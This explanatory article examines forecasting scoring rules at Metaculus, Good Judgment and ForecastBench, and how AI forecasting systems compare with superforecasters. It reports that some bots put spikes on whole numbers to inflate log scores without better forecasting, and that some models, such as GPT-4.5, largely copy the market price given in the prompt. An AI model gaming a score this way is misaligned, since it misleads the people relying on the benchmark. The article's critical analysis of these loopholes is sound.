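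Metaculus concedes that ranking by averages may discourage people from answering some questions. It gives the example of someone with an average of +20 over 40 questions who joins a new question halfway through and does as well as usual from then on. The late start halves that question's score to +10, and the average falls to 19.8. Weighting each question by how long the forecast stood would keep the average at 20. Metaculus has also suggested letting people decide, before they first forecast on a question, whether it will count.

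A score that depends on beating others also gives people a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten forecaster who had started to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. The organisers of Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, which had a $50,000 prize pool, required at least three comments from each participant after the first round drew few. Peer scores add up to zero on every question, so they leave this incentive in place.

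### Gambling for prizes

Forecasters who want to finish near the top, rather than score well on average, may do better by exaggerating, because few rivals will have made the same forecast if a surprising one comes true. Sempere and Lawsen simulated this under Metaculus's older scoring, with five numeric questions, 30 rivals and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, not much more than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting one of the five forecasts raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With 5,000 simulations per strategy, the gain over honest forecasting is too large to be noise, but the difference between distorting one forecast and distorting two could easily be noise. The incentive to distort was much weaker in tournaments with about ten questions or more.

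Tournament prizes before March 2024 made gambling more attractive because each forecaster's share depended on the exponential of their summed Relative scores. The exponential undoes the logarithm in the score, so on a single question the expected prize was close to what it would be under the naive rule of paying people in proportion to the probability they gave the right answer, which rewards exaggeration.

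Since March 2024, each share has been proportional to the square of the forecaster's summed Peer scores, and people with a negative sum get nothing. Skipped questions count as zero, so it is worth answering any question on which one expects to beat the others. But squaring still rewards risk. Leaving aside the rule for negative sums, the average of a squared total S is

E[S²] = (E[S])² + Var(S),

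and a gamble increases the second term. Suppose a forecaster averages +15 per question with a standard deviation of 50. Over five independent questions, the first term is 5,625 and the second is 12,500. Over 100 questions, they are 2.25 million and 250,000, so accuracy matters far more than luck. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. Questions about AI often aren't, though Metaculus tries to compensate by giving related questions less weight.

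### The record on AI questions

In May 2023, Metaculus analysed how its Community Prediction and Metaculus Prediction had performed on questions about AI. The Metaculus Prediction uses a proprietary algorithm to combine the same users' forecasts. Both clearly beat naive baselines. On questions about numbers and dates, they roughly tied on CRPS, at 0.096 for the Community Prediction and 0.103 for the Metaculus Prediction (lower is better). On the log score, the Community Prediction was well ahead, by 0.969 to 0.842 (higher is better).

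The difference comes mainly from overconfidence. On the AI questions where the Community Prediction did worst, it was already too confident, and the algorithm pushed forecasts further towards the extremes. The CRPS, which Metaculus rescales to run from 0 to 1, can't get much worse once a forecast is badly wrong, but the log score can.

Critics had described Metaculus's performance on yes/no questions about AI as near chance. Metaculus replied that this conclusion required either picking a small subset of the questions or treating a Brier score of 0.207 as no better than a coin flip, which would score 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.21 on questions with a true chance of 30% or 70%, so a score of 0.207 may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the skill of the forecasters.

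### Ranking AI forecasters against people

Metaculus also uses log-based scores to compare forecasts made by AI systems with those of its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their track records. In its FutureEval tournaments, it combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and those of the Pros into another. For a yes/no question that resolves Yes, the bots' head-to-head score is

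100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average for every season in which Pros took part. The last column converts each average into how much less probability, or probability density, the bots typically gave to the correct answer.

| Season | Bots' average score | Pros significantly ahead? | Bots' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 11% |
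| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 16% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 0.3% |

As a team, the best bots have therefore almost caught up with the Pros. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots lowers the team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

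The near tie depends partly on the scoring rule. In the spring, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. These margins can be very large. On an earlier question, about whether a Metaculus bot would reach the top 100 of a quarterly contest in early 2025, the Pros said 0.7% and the bots said 81%. A bot did, and the bots gained 475 points, enough to move the average over 99 questions by 4.8 points, almost four times the spring gap. If the Pros had said 5%, the bots' gain would have fallen to 279 points, but the Pros' Brier score would have improved only from 0.99 to 0.90. Yet Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* explains that the bots had failed to find their current rankings, which were far outside the top 100, and were just optimistic about AI progress.

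Numeric questions let bots gain points without forecasting better, because the log score depends only on the height of the forecast curve at the correct answer. If the answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can put a spike on every whole number and nothing in between. People can't easily do this because they have to draw their curves by hand on the website. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts the question to one with separate whole-number outcomes. The CRPS would hardly reward such spikes, because they barely change the probability that the answer lies below any given value. Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so bots escape the penalty for their worst answers.

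Bots now also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. The 40-point lead is weak evidence of which was the better forecaster, since saying 1% instead of 3% on one event that then happens can lower a score by 110 points.

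## The Brier score at Good Judgment and in ForecastBench

Good Judgment scores forecasters on its public site, Good Judgment Open, with the doubled Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2. The figures below use the 0 to 1 scale unless marked otherwise.

The site's software, made by a company called Cultivate Labs, gives a forecaster a Brier score for every day on which they have a forecast standing. An old forecast carries over until the forecaster changes it. The software averages the daily scores and also compares them with the crowd's. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out the formula for the comparison:

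Relative Brier score = (1/T) × Σ (own daily Brier score − crowd's median daily Brier score)

The sum runs over the days on which the forecaster had an active forecast, and T is the number of days the question was open. Negative scores are better. Someone who joins halfway through can gain or lose only about half as much as someone who joined at the start.

Suppose a question is open for two days and resolves Yes, and the crowd's median score is 0.31 on both days. A forecaster who says 75% gets −0.25 if they forecast on both days and −0.125 if they forecast only on the second. A forecaster who says 25% gets +0.25 or +0.125 respectively. Schuler and colleagues object to the last two scores, because the latecomer had more information and was still wrong. They would weight errors near the end more heavily and assign the worst possible score to every day without a forecast. These changes would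 rank the wrong latecomer below the forecaster who was wrong on both days, but they would also reward people for entering 50% on questions they know nothing about.

Good Judgment's best-known use of the Brier score is to pick superforecasters. According to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), each season of the original tournaments lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end of each season, Good Judgment ranked thousands of people and picked the top 2%. Most of them qualified by Brier score, and the rest by their profits in prediction markets. By 2021, people could also qualify through Good Judgment Open.

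Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021) compares superforecasters with ordinary users of the organization's site on the same questions and days. When the users scored about 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, superforecasters averaged 0.14, the score for giving the right answer a 63% probability. When the users' errors were close to zero, the groups scored about the same. Some of this pattern would appear even if the groups were equally skilled, because selecting days when one group did badly makes almost any other group look better.

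### How a proper score becomes improper

If a question resolves early, T shrinks, and each day the question was open counts for more. Sempere and Lawsen proved in 2021 that this makes the score improper. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen by then, the question stays open for a year and resolves No. A forecaster gives a probability of q for the first two weeks and, if nothing has happened by then, 0% for the remaining 50 weeks.

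If the event happens, the opening forecast determines the whole score, (1 − q)². If it doesn't, the opening forecast determines only two weeks out of 52. The expected score is therefore

0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q².

The expected score is lowest where 0.1(1 − q) = 0.0346q, which gives q = 74%. A forecaster who honestly opens with 10% expects a score of 0.081, while one who opens with 74% expects 0.026.

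The distortion comes from the averaging, not the Brier formula. Averaging shrinks the weight on No from 0.9 to 0.0346 and leaves the weight on Yes at 0.1, so any strictly proper rule, including the log score, would have its best expected score at 74%. The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. Sempere and Lawsen also consider a two-year question about an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day and none afterwards. They give the best opening forecast as 99.86%, but they entered the 1% in their formula as 1 instead of 0.01. The correct figure is about 88%, still far above the event's 1% chance.

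Their evidence that this flaw affects real forecasts is thin because it comes from a single question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The early consensus on Good Judgment Open looked too high, which is consistent with the flaw, but they don't think people inflated their forecasts deliberately.

The flaw can also reward "extremizing", or pushing forecasts towards 0% or 100%. In one example, an event has a 25% chance of happening on each of four days. Honest forecasts have an expected score of 0.193, and more extreme ones have a better 0.182. Good Judgment extremized its combined forecasts in the US intelligence tournament it won, so some of its lead could have come from the scoring. Sempere and Lawsen think it would have won anyway. The flaw was worth at most about 20% of the score in their examples, whereas Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters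 were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team.

Their corrected score divides by the question's scheduled length even if the question resolves early, which has the same effect as the zeros Metaculus assigns after an early resolution. With this correction, honest forecasts in the four-day example score better than extreme ones, at 0.154 against 0.160.

It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has adopted the correction. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a now-closed platform that ran on the same software, had a partial remedy by early 2024. It scored some questions about "the next six months" in monthly batches, which limited how much an early Yes could shorten the scoring period.

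Neither remedy helps with forecasters who care more about points they could win soon. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell, the RAND platform's predecessor, about a question on whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. The forecaster wrote that a Yes would bring a lot of points, while a No would come only at the end, when they would probably no longer care about their score. Long-range questions about AI can also resolve Yes early but No only at the end.

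### Which questions to answer

A low average Brier score can reflect easy questions as well as good forecasts. A forecaster who knows the true chance p and reports it has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at 1% and 0.25 at 50%. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants to keep an average of 0.09 should therefore skip every question with a true chance between 10% and 90%, even when they know the exact probability. Any forecast between 30% and 70% will worsen their average whatever the outcome.

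The relative Brier score removes the advantage of easy questions but discourages people from answering questions on which the crowd is already confident. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster who is certain it won't happen gives it 0%. Sempere and Lawsen put the forecaster's gain at 0.00125, half the squared gap, while the usual formula gives 0.0025. Both figures are tiny next to the average relative score of −0.05 or better that they observed among good forecasters, so answering would pull a good forecaster's average towards zero. One forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative earned a relative score of −0.000163 on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023.

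Adding up relative scores, as CSET-Foretell did, removes the reason to skip but can reward copying. Suppose two people say 10% and 30%, and a third copies their average, 20%. The third person's Brier score is 0.01 better than the average of the other two, whether the answer is Yes or No. The advantage comes from comparing forecasters with the crowd's mean score. Under the formula that Schuler and colleagues describe, which uses the median score, someone who copies the median forecast gets a relative score of about zero.

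### How ForecastBench compares people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, limits AI systems' choice of questions. Systems must answer at least 95% to appear on the leaderboard, and each missing forecast counts as a forecast of 50%. Every round has 250 "market" questions, taken from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and 250 "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. The two halves count equally.

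The difficulty is in comparing these systems with people. In Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis of the benchmark's code and data, the human side consists of 39 superforecasters who forecast once, in July 2024. Recent models have answered entirely different questions, so a difference in raw Brier scores might only mean that one set was easier. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score:

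Adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830, which was 0.0173 better than the market's 0.1003. Subtracting that margin from 0.0769, the average difficulty of all market questions, gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from how forecasters did on them.

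The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that it does for the average forecaster, who does better relative to the market when the price is close to 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

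### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the institute replaced the adjusted Brier score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds gave superforecasters 70.6% and the two best AI systems 67.9%, from Brier scores of 0.086 and 0.103. An index of 70.6% is what a forecaster would get by saying 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that doesn't. It isn't the share of questions that superforecasters got right.

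The new scale leaves the ranking unchanged, but it moved the projected date at which AI systems would match superforecasters from March to May 2027. The date moved because the institute had fitted a straight line to the best models' scores over time, and a straight line becomes a curve when you take the square root of the scores. Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to linear on one scale than on the other. The two-month shift is also small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the new date ran from April 2026 to May 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had earlier given a projected date of November 2026, with the same gap of 0.017 in Brier score.

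The index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues also say it is, on the grounds that it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out the mistake under their post. Propriety concerns average scores over possible outcomes, and taking a square root changes those averages. On a single question the index depends only on the absolute error, which their own footnote shows is not proper. If the true chance is 30%, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one who says 0% has an expected error of 0.30.

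The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. The table shows the best report for someone who gives the same forecast on several independent questions, each with a true chance of 30%.

| Number of questions | Report with the best expected Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 10 | about 28% |
| 100 | about 29.8% |

When the number of questions N is larger, the best report is roughly p − (1 − 2p)/(2N). ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions, so its forecasters gain almost nothing from dishonesty. The index would be a bad way to score someone on only a few questions.

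### Have AI systems caught up?

In the first comparison, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. Superforecasters still led in October 2025, when *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) announced an updated benchmark. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They could still differ in skill, since a test can miss a real difference. Cassi's system, which combines several models with searches for recent information, had moved ahead on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

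The market scores show how much the Brier Index can move for other reasons. The last row is the score for submitting the market price on the day forecasts were due.

| Brier Index on market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' index fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty of the questions, which lowered everyone's index. A forecaster's index can therefore be compared with others from the same day, but not with their own from months earlier. Even on the same day, the percentage gap between two scores can mislead, because it depends on the average difficulty. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated that the best AI's Brier score on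 market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. With August's average difficulty, the same performances would have scored about 0.080 and 0.060, a gap of about a third.

Cassi's one-point lead in August is also well within the margin of error. Its system beat the market by 0.022 in Brier score and the superforecasters by 0.017, but the 95% interval for the superforecasters alone ran from 0.002 to 0.035.

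### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how they compare with AI systems. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, two years earlier. The institute had itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects that after another round of the same kind, the new human forecasts would become outdated too.

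Good Judgment also says the 2024 round left out much of what makes superforecasters accurate. They worked largely alone, under time pressure, and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment says about eight people answered each question, while it uses at least 16 for even a basic client job. A reader of the institute's work made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare one model with the median of a group of people. This applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts. Both complaints are reasonable, because the benchmark doesn't compare one person with one model, or the best team of people with the best team of models.

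The choice of questions is harder to defend. Developers know where the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. A model can also answer some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, by looking up data. Good Judgment says its clients more often ask about new situations with little data, and usually want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of numbers. ForecastBench has asked only yes/no questions, but the institute plans to add questions about ranges.

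As an alternative test, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because their certainty improved their Brier score by only 0.006 compared with a forecast of 92%.

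Good Judgment wants people and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the organization has invited the leading AI companies to such a contest and none has accepted.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a model can get a respectable score on market questions by repeating that price. The institute found that GPT-4.5 did almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained in July that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were doing the same.

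In August, Dominus checked how a system would score on market questions if it simply repeated the market price given in the prompt. It would score 70.9, and about three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying it.

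But copying doesn't explain the best scores. Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above the copying score, and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 4.7 points above it. Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the later market price, from the day forecasts were due, and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat it by margins that would be significant in a single test, but a few such results would arise by chance in 527 tests. Dominus takes these two more seriously because others had singled them out before the analysis.

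Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) finds that, across 25 ForecastBench rounds, leading models added almost no information to the market price and larger models did no better. In the one round with human forecasts, superforecasters added much more than the models did.

The institute addresses the copying problem through the difficulty adjustment, which subtracts the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster can rank above the market only by beating it. The institute told Dominus that it uses the price from the due date, rather than the older one in the prompt, because systems on the main leaderboard have tools and can look up newer information. The adjustment prevents a forecaster from winning by copying the price, but it doesn't show how much of a score comes from the price. Dominus suggests marking the score earned by copying the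 price on the leaderboard.

About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Improving on the market price for these questions improves the Brier score only slightly, so the ranking depends mostly on the other half.
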